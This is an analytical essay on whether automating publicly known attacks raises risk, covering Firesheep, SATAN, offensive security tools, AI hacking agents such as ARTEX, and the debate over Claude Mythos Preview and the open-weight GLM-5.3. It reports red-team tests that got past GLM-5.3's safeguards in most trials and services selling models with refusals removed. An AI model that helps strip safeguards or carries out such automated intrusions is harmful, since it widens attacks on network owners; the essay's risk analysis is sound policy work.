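# When Automating a Known Attack Changes the Risk It Poses

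## The "already available" argument and what automation can change

The "already available" argument is a common defence of releasing something that could help people do harm, such as an attack tool, a sensitive scientific paper or an AI model. In short, the argument is that the attack was already public, so the release adds no risk. Much of the dispute over it concerns automation, meaning software that does steps of an attack that a person previously had to do. Releasing such software may change who attacks and how often, even if it contains no new ideas.

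Firesheep, a free Firefox extension that software developer Eric Butler released in October 2010, is an early and well-documented case. Most big websites at the time encrypted a visitor's password but not the browsing that followed. Anyone on the same open wifi network with the right knowledge could therefore take over the visitor's logged-in account, an attack known as sidejacking. Firesheep reduced the attack to a double-click on the victim's name and photo, and Netcraft's *Firesheep brings session hijacking to the masses* noted that the user needed no specialist knowledge.

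Krebs on Security (2010) quoted Butler calling the flaw "a widely known problem that has been talked about to death". When people questioned the ethics of releasing Firesheep, Butler replied on a personal blog, in codebutler's *Firesheep, a week later*, that "similar tools have existed for years" and that the blame therefore lay with the companies that had left their users exposed. The history supports Butler. In codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later*, Butler and Ian Gallagher, a security consultant, traced papers and tools on the subject back to at least 2004 and listed other tools from 2007, 2008 and 2009.

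Mike Fratto, an editor who had long favoured publishing security flaws in full, agreed in *Releasing Firesheep* (2010) that the problem was known and that websites were ignoring it, but still called it irresponsible to release "a tool my grandmother could use".

The same defence came up in 2026 over ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents (language models that plan and act with little supervision) to break into computer networks. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the program's author published it on 26 July and withdrew it on 8 October. The withdrawal came after attackers had begun to use it, and other people kept distributing copies. Cox (2026) spoke to several of them for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, and the quotation in the title states the argument.

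The "already available" argument is stronger for the tenth person to host a copy than it was for the author in July. Withdrawing a tool does not remove the copies people have already made. When the security company ThreatBook discontinued a similar program, CyberStrikeAI, in November 2026, users had already made more than 1,300 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). Each person who redistributes such a tool can truthfully say that one more copy hardly matters, but only because so many others have also redistributed it.

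### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method is public.
2. Whoever wants the method can get it.
3. So releasing it again, in whatever form, adds no harm.

Butler did not put the argument so bluntly, and mentioned earlier tools mainly to show that Facebook and Twitter could not claim ignorance. But Butler also rejected the idea that such a tool "turns otherwise innocent people evil", which comes close to the argument's conclusion that the people who would attack were attackers already.

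Some critics deny that the method is already public. They argue that the public record contains only fragments or an incomplete description, and that the release puts the pieces together. This argument would not have applied to sidejacking in 2010, because the full method was already public, and Fratto did not make it.

Critics of the argument more often dispute the claim about access. People can find and read a method yet be unable to carry it out. Fratto complained that sidejacking had been possible before Firesheep but "wasn't trivial for your average bear". The Harvard Crimson (2010) made the same point about students, writing that the attack had always been easy "for those in the know" and that Firesheep now offered it to spiteful exes and disgruntled coworkers. Butler and Gallagher acknowledged that the earlier tools had mostly stayed with "tech-savy people, hackers and geeks", and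 that Firesheep did exactly what those tools did with a simpler interface. This supports their defence that Firesheep did nothing new, but it also supports the critics' point that it let more people carry out the attack.

A critic can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The weak point is easiest to see in disputes over open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Opponents of a release say it would let something dangerous happen on a large scale. Defenders reply that it can already happen on a smaller scale, and that anyone who objects to the release should also object to the existing source. They argue that if a model that teaches biology is too dangerous to publish, then so are biology textbooks, and since that is absurd, the model must be fine to publish.

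The reply works only if the balance of good and bad stays the same as the activity grows, and it need not. Suppose, with invented figures, that one learner in 10,000 would go on to cause a disaster that undoes all the good the others do. The chance of at least one disaster among n learners is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 100 learners that is about 1%, and a society might reasonably accept it for the sake of the other 99. For 100,000 learners it is above 99.9%. Tolerating the small number commits nobody to tolerating the large one. (The example also assumes that the newcomers are no more dangerous than the people who were learning before. If textbooks and teachers screen people in some way, the comparison gets worse for the release.)

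Others, including Butler, think "no harm" understates the case for release, because a release can make everyone safer. Firesheep was meant to shame websites into encrypting everything, and Butler wrote that true success would come when the tool no longer worked. Fratto doubted that any real good would follow. That was too pessimistic, because about two weeks later The Register (2010) reported that Facebook had responded to the release by announcing plans to encrypt whole sessions.

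This defence fits poorly with the claim that nothing had changed. The earlier tools had prompted very little action, as Butler and Gallagher complained. Firesheep got a response because its ease of use, the same quality that worried Fratto, brought the attack to a mass audience. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2010) noted that the problem was not new, but that the tool's ease of use and publicity had drawn attention to it.

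### How public is "public"?

Part of the problem is that a flaw can be called "public" at several stages, and an attacker has much more work left at some stages than at others.

A zero-day is a flaw that its vendor does not yet know about. Once the flaw is disclosed, it becomes an n-day, and by then the vendor usually offers a fix, or patch. The patch protects a system only after it is installed there. Between the patch's release and its installation, a period called the patch gap, the flaw is public and the system is still open to attack.

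An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the owner did not permit. Researchers often publish a proof of concept, which is code showing that an attack on the flaw is possible. It may only demonstrate the attack on a test machine, and an attacker may have to do much more work before it is useful against a real target. Offensive security tools, by contrast, are finished programs written to test defences by attacking them, and criminals can run them too. Firesheep, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are examples.

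For any attack except a zero-day, someone can plausibly say that it is already public. An n-day counts as public whether it is described in a paragraph or built into a program that runs at the click of a button. Sidejacking papers and tools had been public since at least 2004, though mostly experts used the tools. The remedy, encrypting a site's pages, was also public, and Gmail had already adopted it in 2010. Most other sites had not, and their users could do little about it because only the website could properly encrypt its own pages.

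### Counting the harm

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep these disputes apart. Over a given period, say a year:

expected harm = number of able and willing actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

The marginal risk of a release is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. The baseline is the world without the release, including the tools and knowledge people already have. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies the idea to open AI models, comparing them with closed models and with existing technology such as web search.

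If an attack is known and somebody uses it, the product of these four factors is above zero, but that does not show how large any factor is or whether a release would change it. Butler's remark about innocent people is a good test. Suppose that in some city 1,000 people would like to read another person's messages and ten of them know how. A tool that lets all of them do it raises the number of able and willing actors from ten to 1,000 without changing what anyone wants.

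Automation can make an attack cheaper or faster, reduce the skill it requires, or let one person run it against more targets. These changes often occur together, but they affect different factors in the risk.

When an attack becomes cheaper, people who could not afford it before can carry it out, and those who could afford it can make more attempts on the same budget. Poorer targets also become worth attacking, because an attack makes financial sense only if it is likely to bring in more than it costs. The average harm per successful attack may therefore fall while the total harm rises.

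A lower skill requirement mainly increases the number of people able to carry out an attack. The newcomers may be clumsier than the existing experts, which would lower the average chance of success. They may also want different things. The Harvard Crimson thought Firesheep would do little damage in a coffee shop, where people could only spy on strangers, and far more in a college library, where everybody knows everybody else. Students had a particular interest in their classmates that the existing experts lacked, so harm per success changed along with the number of actors.

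Greater scale means that each attacker makes more attempts. The FBI's alert of 13 November about ARTEX, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that the program lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Italy's cyber agency, in a warning quoted by The Hacker News, said that the quality of a traditional operation depends strictly on the skill and resources of its human operators, and that agents loosen that limit even for attackers with little organisation behind them.

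Speed is the hardest of the four to place. A faster attack leaves time for more attempts. It can also raise the chance of success, since the attacker may finish before the defenders notice or close the patch gap. According to the FBI, some intrusions with ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access (an administrator's level of control) in under three hours. But John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Sabin (2026) in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity and may be easier to detect. Sabin adds that a thief may not care about detection if the data is gone before anyone intervenes. Whether the speed outweighs any added risk of detection will depend on how quickly a particular defender reacts.

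Because the factors multiply, doubling three of them makes the expected harm eight times as large. Changes can also offset each other. If a release brings in ten times as many attackers, but the publicity leads defenders to cut the chance of success to a twentieth of what it was, expected harm halves. Firesheep may have had a similar mix of effects, letting more people attack in the first weeks and leaving fewer sites vulnerable later on. Nobody in 2010 seems to have counted the attacks. Butler reported over 129,000 downloads in little more than a day, and eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep* put the total at more than 339,000 within days. But many of those people were curious or were testing their own accounts, so the number of downloads doesn't show how many attacks took place.

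### Which step the software does

Take an invented attack with three steps, which cost 5, 5 and 990. The unit could be dollars or hours. One attempt costs 1,000.

Now suppose someone releases software that does the first two steps for nothing. An attempt then costs 990, a saving of 1%. If the software does the third step instead, an attempt costs 10, a saving of 99%. Before either release, an attacker with 10,000 to spend could make ten attempts. The attacker can still make only ten with the first program, with 100 left over, but can make 1,000 with the second.

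The method was equally well known in both cases, so the "already available" argument applies equally to both releases. It therefore cannot be used to distinguish a trivial release from one that multiplies attempts by a hundred. The releases differ in whether the software does the bottleneck step, the one that limits how often the attack happens because it is the scarcest or most expensive.

The number of steps a program automates doesn't show how much risk it adds either. The nearly harmless program automates two steps out of three, while the dangerous one automates a single step. The FBI's statement that ARTEX automates "multiple phases" of an intrusion is therefore not enough to determine how much risk ARTEX adds. We would also need to know how hard each phase was before, and for which attackers.

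The answer can also change after a release. Once the third step is free, an attempt costs 10, and a program that does only the first step saves half of that, compared with half of one percent before. Someone who judged the program harmless before the release would have been right, but would need to judge it again afterward.

The effort a step takes also depends on who is attempting it. Firesheep saved people who had used the earlier sidejacking tools a little effort on something they could already do. For a student with no technical background, learning how to do it would have been most of the effort. Fratto, who was not a novice, downloaded and installed Firesheep and had taken over his wife's Facebook session after three minutes.

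## The case that releasing a known attack adds little risk

The "already available" argument is older than computers. In 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked English locks reputed to be completely secure, including one made by the firm of Bramah that took him sixteen days. In the dispute that followed, some people questioned whether anyone should discuss the weaknesses of locks in public.

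In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, which Charles Tomlinson edited in 1853, Hobbs and Dodd called it a fallacy to worry that discussing lock-picking would help criminals. They wrote that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. They compared the worry to timid readers' earlier fear that reports of how London's milk was adulterated would teach the trick. Those reports taught only the customers, because "milkmen knew all about it before, whether they practised it or not".

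Hobbs and Dodd also thought that any harm would be "much more than counterbalanced by good". This is a more modest claim than that publication does no harm, and there is some evidence for the good. Tomlinson had consulted a Professor Cowper of King's College, who predicted that exposing bad locks would push inventors to make better ones. After Hobbs picked Bramah's lock, the firm responded by refitting it with its latest improvements and renewing its public challenge, according to Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*.

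The evidence about rogues is thinner. In a reply noted at the front of the treatise, a Mr. Smyth, who defended the Bramah lock, said that Hobbs's own best workman had failed to pick an ordinary Bramah box lock, and that another man had spent a year of evenings on a cellar-door lock without opening it. Smyth meant this as praise for the lock, but it also suggests that knowing a Bramah lock could be picked was of little use to most people. It is hard to see why burglars would have done better than Hobbs's best workman. The claim about rogues is easier to believe for cheap locks.

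### SATAN

The same dispute broke out in 1995 over SATAN, a free program by Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema that checked networked computers for security flaws. Fisher's *A Look at SATAN*, written for the US government response team CIAC just before the release, described how the program moved systematically through part of the internet and probed each machine that responded. The Oakland Tribune compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses" (quoted in O'Reilly's *Protecting Networks with SATAN*, 1998).

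Venema (1995), in *satan*, explained that SATAN reported problems "without actually exploiting them" and gave the user a tutorial on each. The flaws it reported were not new. Wontroba (1999), in *Protecting Networks with SATAN*, a review of a manual for the program, called them "reputedly widely known in cracking circles" and thought that system administrators ought to know them too.

*SUMMARY :SATAN*, a message to a mailing list for system administrators, put the defence most plainly when it said that SATAN checked nothing "arcane or difficult to do manually". The message added that SATAN's great advantage was being able to check many machines at once. That would be useful to an administrator with 500 machines, but also to an intruder with a list of 500 machines belonging to strangers. The defence therefore depends on administrators having gained more from this scale than intruders did.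 This is plausible for SATAN, because an administrator could fix whatever the program found, while an intruder still had to work out how to break in.

Farmer and Venema released the program in stages. Under the plan reproduced in *Summary*, another mailing-list message, selected expert sites got the program on 24 February and selected major sites got it on 15 March, when the public got only the documentation. The public got the program on 5 April. The staged release may have been ordinary software testing, but it also gave defenders time to prepare. Staff at the CERT Coordination Center, which helped organisations respond to security incidents, examined a test version and based their first advisory on it.

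### Three claims about offensive tools

The full-disclosure movement went further than SATAN by publishing flaws in full, often with working exploits. Its supporters believed that vendors would otherwise leave the flaws unfixed while intruders used them. Metasploit, a free program that HD Moore started in 2003, gathered exploits for many known flaws behind a common interface. Because it exploited flaws, its defenders could not use Venema's argument that SATAN stopped short of doing so. They argued that a tester who breaks in can convince an owner who would ignore a written warning.

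By 2019 the argument was about offensive security tools in general. Andrew Thompson, a critic of their unrestricted release, had written that it had "no viable justification". The blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* replied that attackers already have the tools, that secrecy mainly keeps information from defenders, and that restricted tools leak anyway. People often treat these as one claim, but they need separating because they rest on different evidence and one can be true where another is false.

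Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, is the post's best example of a tool that attackers had before its public release. Its author released it only after someone had stolen it at a conference in Russia. If the thieves already had the program, publication mostly helped people who did not, and many defensive products can now counter it. But this reasoning applies only to the thieves and anyone they shared it with. According to the post, open tools have also made attacks easier to set up, but attackers who use them are more likely to be caught because defenders can study the same tools and learn to recognise them. In terms of the accounting above, open tools increase the number of able actors but reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds.

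That works best against targets that somebody is monitoring. The claim that secrecy keeps defenders uninformed has a similar limit. According to the blog post, gating access to such tools "handicaps the weakest and most vulnerable", who could otherwise test their own systems for free. Some of them could, but a small firm with no security staff may never run the tool or act on its findings, and an attacker can still run it against that firm.

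The claim also had supporters in 2026. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns that only one organisation can find and fix the flaws in a closed codebase, while attackers with AI are getting better at discovering them from outside. The commentary *when guardrails go wrong*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues more broadly that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and that open models make cyber defence easier. Both arguments can hold even if attackers gain something from a release, as long as defenders gain more.

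People who claim that restriction fails usually cite Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool whose maker vetted its buyers. According to the 2019 blog post, most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were still running cracked copies, though the post gives no figures. Its other example is the Shadow Brokers, a group that published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The reasoning is that if the NSA could not keep its tools secret, a group of trusted security firms is unlikely to do so.

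The blog post also counts the NSA leak as a benefit, because vendors fixed the flaws and defenders learned to recognise the tools. This seems to overstate the benefit, because Microsoft had published the fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue, the best known of the tools, a month before the leak. WannaCry, the malware that disrupted hospitals and companies around the world in May 2017, used EternalBlue to spread to machines whose owners had not installed the fix.

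The claim that restricted tools leak is also in some tension with the claim that attackers already have them. Criminals who went to the trouble of cracking Cobalt Strike presumably did not have something just as good. But if a tool would have leaked anyway, releasing it only brings the harm forward, and the added harm depends on how much earlier criminals get it. Suppose a tool adds ten attacks a month once criminals have it, to use an invented figure. Releasing it two months before it would have leaked adds 20 attacks, while releasing it five years before adds 600.

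Powerful AI capabilities can spread without a leak, because a competitor can build an equivalent model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed powerful offensive AI could no longer be confined to benign users.

### Lambert on an open-weight Mythos

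The "Mythos debate" in Uren's title was about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) called it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected defenders. Over the following months, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that an open-weight release would have been far less terrible than many people feared.

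The old argument applies less well here, because such a model can find flaws that nobody has published, and attackers cannot already know about those. Lambert's case rested at first on the cost of running the model. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April, Lambert guessed that running it would take about a hundred high-end chips, costing some $10,000 a day. Far more people could download such a model than could run it, so Lambert argued that a release would strengthen the best attackers but "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". Lambert did accept that cyber abuse might be a red line that made some open releases "morally grey".

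The cost argument is weaker now. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). When Anthropic tested the model, an exploit for one published flaw cost $20.40, Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*. Attackers do not need their own hardware either, because some services sell access to open models with their refusals removed, as Lambert (2026) discussed with Florian Brand on the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*.

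GLM-5.3, however, gave Lambert better evidence than an estimate, because people could observe what happened once an open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview in at least one skill. Blanco reported that in Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert added that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. Security incidents would have clearly increased, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

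Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had reached a different conclusion a week earlier. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, and judged that the model significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, while also helping defenders. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Fasano and colleagues measured what an attacker could do with the model, while Lambert looked for signs that attackers had done it.

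Lambert's evidence was still rather weak. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to work out what they used. As Blanco pointed out, an attack can also happen without anyone linking it to a particular model. Lambert noted that public reports attributed most of the known AI attacks to closed models, not open ones, but this may be partly because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse and report it, whereas nobody can monitor a model on an attacker's computer in the same way. A quiet September is also little evidence of what would have happened in April, because by September defenders with access to Mythos had had months to find and fix flaws.

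### Lambert's second thoughts

Later in October, researchers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software. The most serious was in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *The Hackening* that several groups had found it with an OpenAI model, and that news of it got out more than six hours before the fix was due to be released. The model was closed, so the episode did not really test Lambert's claim about open weights, but it did make a calm forecast harder to maintain.

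Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. Lambert checked whether anyone had really predicted catastrophe, and found that the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert still largely stood by the October essay but was "nervous about it".

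Lambert now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. The main concession was that "fine" undersells this change for anybody who had not been expecting turbulence. Lambert also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had talked soberly about a new period of instability. But Lambert thought the important distinction was between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and the infrastructure had not gone down.

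Lambert also argued that finding an exploit is "only one step in a multi-stage process". Epoch AI, a research group, had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that let an attacker take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert agreed that this was serious, but said the attacker would still have to host the page and wait for victims.

This is true, but how reassuring it is depends on which step was holding criminals back. They have lured people to malicious pages for decades. If they lacked a working browser exploit, a model that supplies one cheaply could make a big difference. If they already had more exploits than they could use, and the hard part was turning stolen files into money, the model would change much less. Lambert's Firefox example doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

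### What would refute the view

Lambert called the warnings about open-weight models "a falsifiable prediction" that current models would cripple digital infrastructure and do substantial harm of a kind not seen before. If that happened and investigators traced the harm to an open model, Lambert would clearly have been wrong.

Releases could add a lot of risk even if the prediction fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country suffers 1,000 serious intrusions a year and a release raises that to 3,000, all of familiar kinds. The power stays on, and Lambert could fairly call the change an acceleration. But the release adds 2,000 intrusions a year, which few people would consider a small risk.

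A better test would be whether attacks rise after a release by more than the existing trend predicts, and whether they rise more for the flaws the tool covers than for similar flaws it does not. Showing that criminals had adopted the tool would not be enough, because they might have switched from one that was just as good. Finding users who had never managed such an attack before would be much more telling, because Hobbs and Dodd's reply about rogues assumes that there are hardly any such people.

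The claim about defenders would be doubtful if owners patched no faster and detected no more attacks after a release than before it. The claim about leaks would fail for any restricted tool that criminals took several years to obtain, or that only a handful of them ever obtained.

This evidence will take time for open-weight models, and Blanco reported that Lambert expects the true answer to take years. It would help if both sides said in advance how many incidents they expect, and by when. The warnings Lambert quoted don't include a number or a date, and the term "acceleration" doesn't specify them either, so both sides could claim to have been right after a bad year.

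## The case that public knowledge is not the same as usable attacks

A publicly known attack can still take a lot of work to carry out. An attacker has to find the published method, choose a version that suits the target, assemble the pieces, debug whatever fails, and then run the attack on a real system. On the opposing view, this work is what protects most targets, so a release that removes the work also removes the protection. Criminals evidently think the work is worth paying to avoid, since they rent exploit kits, packaged sets of exploits that an unskilled customer can run.

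Automating part of an attack can help novices much more than experts. If a novice has an even chance of getting through each of those five steps, the chance of getting through all of them is 1 in 32. If a tool does the middle three, it rises to 1 in 4. For an expert who manages each step 95% of the time, the chance rises only from 77% to 90%. With ten such experts and 1,000 such novices, the tool raises the number of successful attackers from about 39 to about 259, and nearly all the new ones are novices. The figures are invented, and they assume that success at one step doesn't affect the odds at the next. But they show how a release could multiply attacks even if every expert already had the attack.

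In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who heads the IBM team that simulates attacks on clients, recalled that six years earlier a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab and debug failures, which gave defenders time. Fussell thinks AI models trained on public security research are now closing the gap between reading about a technique and being able to use it. This is a practitioner's impression, without figures. It carries some weight because Fussell had long thought that sharing among professionals usually did more good than harm, and now doubts that this will remain true.

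### Who pays for the attacker's tools

Andrew Thompson, the critic of offensive security tools, worked for Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. In a tweet quoted in Miessler's *comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, Thompson wrote that the tools help security, but that releasing them on the public internet "is not the best way to do it".

Richard Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, credited Thompson and argued that defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive. Intruders used to pay to develop their own tools, but now penetration testers and researchers were paying for that work. Bejtlich was particularly exasperated by Empire, a free program for controlling computers after a break-in. He asked on Twitter, "SO WHY ARE YOU UPDATING IT?" after its maintainers predicted that attackers would keep using it.

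The usual answer is that attackers who couldn't get a free tool would write their own. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post sympathetic to Thompson, accepts this but points out that a gang has limited time and money, so building its own tools would leave it less of both for everything else.

Bejtlich also doubted that attackers already had the tools. In Bejtlich's view, public researchers were by 2019 at least as capable as many of the top intrusion groups, so a release could give even those groups something new. The evidence is ambiguous because investigators often found top groups using public tools but, as Bejtlich admitted, could not tell whether a group had set aside a tool of its own, in which case the release saved it very little work.

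The argument about all other attackers is stronger. Top groups are few and ignore most organisations, whereas any criminal can use a tool once it is public. Shared tools also make it harder to work out who carried out an attack. Even *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, the blog post written against Thompson, concedes this last point.

Defenders can also learn from a public tool, but only if they have staff to study it. Bejtlich cited a 2018 study by the research firm Gartner of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, 35% of which had no cybersecurity staff. The figure doesn't measure break-ins, so it doesn't show that free tools harmed these organisations, but it suggests that many of them were unable to benefit.

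### Public facts in biology

Biologists have a similar dispute over information hazards, meaning true information whose spread may cause harm or help somebody cause it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that the danger of publicising such information depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know it already or will soon work it out, so sharing it mostly helps everyone else. But publicising even something easy to rediscover can be risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it on their own. Hobbs and Dodd's confidence that rogues already knew about lock-picking is therefore justified only when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated.

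Drawing attention to public information can add risk even if nobody adds a new fact. Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme. A public outcry over a paper can have the same effect, since readers learn from it which approach the experts find most frightening. Critics who complain loudly after a paper is published may therefore make things worse.

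Collecting information adds risk in another way, because many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argue that each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover matters most, and it may be a practical skill that no paper contains. Gathering the easy pieces in one place therefore does little harm until someone publishes the hard one.

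Simplified information can also substitute for money, equipment or training. Lewis and colleagues think it may be particularly hazardous where a shortage of those resources holds attackers back.

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* extends the argument to citations. The paper deliberately omits the references for one paragraph, arguing that linking to a public hazard seems nearly harmless but "each instance contributes to a tragedy of the commons". The same reasoning applies to the people who kept copying ARTEX. This reasoning seems right about the combined effect, but it gives an author no way to judge how much one citation adds, and one author's restraint achieves little if others keep citing.

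Lewis and colleagues did not conclude that scientists should keep more secrets in general. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the strain, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. The secrecy had mainly hindered efforts to find out how dangerous the toxin was. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the existing system sometimes allowed too much disclosure, and gave the publication of the horsepox synthesis as a recent example.

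### What courts have made of "already public"

American judges have twice had to decide whether it matters that information is already public. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company allegedly had links to organised crime. The FBI held such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. The reporters asked only for matters of public record, which anyone could in principle find in courthouse files.

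The Court refused, seeing "a vast difference" between records scattered across the country's courthouses, archives and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. It reasoned that if the summaries were freely available, nobody would need to ask the FBI for them. It also held that a compilation can affect privacy more than all its separate parts do, and that people have an interest in the "practical obscurity" of their records.

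The reasoning about demand also applies quite well to attack tools. If everyone could already carry out an attack, few people would download software to do it, though an expert might do so to save ten minutes.

The parallel is otherwise loose. The Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and publishing a rap sheet invades privacy as soon as someone reads it, whereas a published exploit does no damage until someone uses it. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to a rule that covered every rap sheet, giving the example of a candidate for Congress who had been convicted of tax fraud five years before. A rule against every compilation of attack methods would have the same problem, because defenders rely on compilations too.

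The other case is closer, because it involved files that automate much of the work of making a weapon. Defense Distributed, a group that wants to make gun designs freely available, posted files for 3D-printed guns at the end of 2012, and the State Department told it to take them down. The department argued that anyone with a commercial 3D printer could use the files to generate a lethal firearm "automatically". In 2018 it changed course and agreed to let the group publish, and several states sued.

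The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), blocked publication while the case continued. Defense Distributed and its allies had argued that nine of the files were already online, so posting them again could not cause the harm the states feared. Judge Robert Lasnik gave four answers:

- It was unclear how available the files were. That someone might find them in "the dark or remote recesses of the internet" did not make it harmless to post them on a well-known site.
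- Nobody had shown that the government had approved the earlier postings, and without approval the files did not legally count as being in the public domain.
- Many other files had not been released at all, including any that the group would develop in future.
- The group's determination to publish, and the alarm this caused in Congress and elsewhere, suggested that publishing would make a difference.

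Only the point about remote recesses directly answers the "already available" argument, because if it is right, not everyone who wants the files can get them. The point about approval is purely legal. The point about future files is sound but concerns files that were not yet available. The inference from determination and alarm is weak, because people will fight hard for a principle and can be alarmed by something harmless.

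The states' likely success rested mainly on the government's failure to give Congress 30 days' notice, so Lasnik did not have to measure how much easier the site would have made things. He later ruled the release unlawful, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Court agrees with AG Ferguson*. The government then tried again with a formal rule. Another judge blocked it in March 2020, and an appeals court vacated that judge's order in April 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). The appeals judges had to consider whether courts may review such decisions at all, which has no bearing on how much it matters that a file is already online.

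### A tenfold fall in cost

Both courts held that easier access can matter, but neither said how much easier it has to be. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) proposed a numerical threshold. It responded to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following a car for four weeks was too expensive for most investigations. Bankston and Soltani agreed, but complained that the opinion contained no data on cost.

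They therefore worked out what surveillance costs per hour. An average FBI agent cost about $130,962 a year for 2,600 hours of work, or roughly $50 an hour. Following somebody on foot without being noticed took about five agents, or $250 an hour. At that rate, 28 days of continuous surveillance would cost $168,000. Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb is that a new technique probably violates an expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. For a technique that replaces the team on foot, the threshold is $25 an hour.

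The rule partly works for attacks. In the earlier three-step example, a tenfold threshold would flag the program that cut the total cost a hundredfold but not the one that cut it by 1%, provided that someone measures the cost of the whole attack.

Measuring only one step of an attack can be very misleading. Santa Clara University describes Meatpistol, a program by two members of Salesforce's security team that cut the time needed to create new forms of malware code from days to seconds. A Salesforce executive stopped them from releasing it. A cut from one day to ten seconds, for example, is a reduction of more than 8,000-fold, far past any threshold. But if that step made up 5% of the cost of an intrusion, the total cost would fall by at most 5%.

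The larger difficulty is that Bankston and Soltani left out fixed costs such as equipment, because police spread them over many cases, whereas Bejtlich's complaint is about the fixed cost of developing the tool. Suppose a tool costs $100,000 to build and each intrusion then costs $1,000. A gang planning ten intrusions pays $11,000 for each, and a gang planning 1,000 pays $1,100. If somebody releases the tool for free, both pay $1,000 per intrusion. That cuts the small gang's costs by a factor of eleven and the large gang's by about 9%, so the release crosses the threshold only for the small gang.

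A ratio also leaves out what the attacker stands to gain. If an attack brings in $50, cutting its cost from $1,000 to $100 still leaves it unprofitable. Cutting the cost from $60 to $40 makes it profitable, though that is a drop of only a third. A series of small releases can also add up to a large reduction without any one of them coming close to the tenfold threshold. Seven tools that each cut the cost by 30% together cut it about twelvefold.

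So the tenfold rule doesn't carry over as a test of whether a release is harmful, though it may still be a useful sign that a release deserves a closer look. Courts can also respond to cheap surveillance by requiring a warrant, but nobody can require one of a stranger who has downloaded a tool.

### How much easier is too easy?

The best reply to the critics is that their argument would condemn almost anything useful. Search engines, textbooks and programming languages all save attackers work. InfoWorld's *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* (2000) argued that the logic that would make security researchers liable would also make a steak knife manufacturer liable. The blog post against Thompson pointed out that companies that investigate break-ins publish reports that also show attackers what works.

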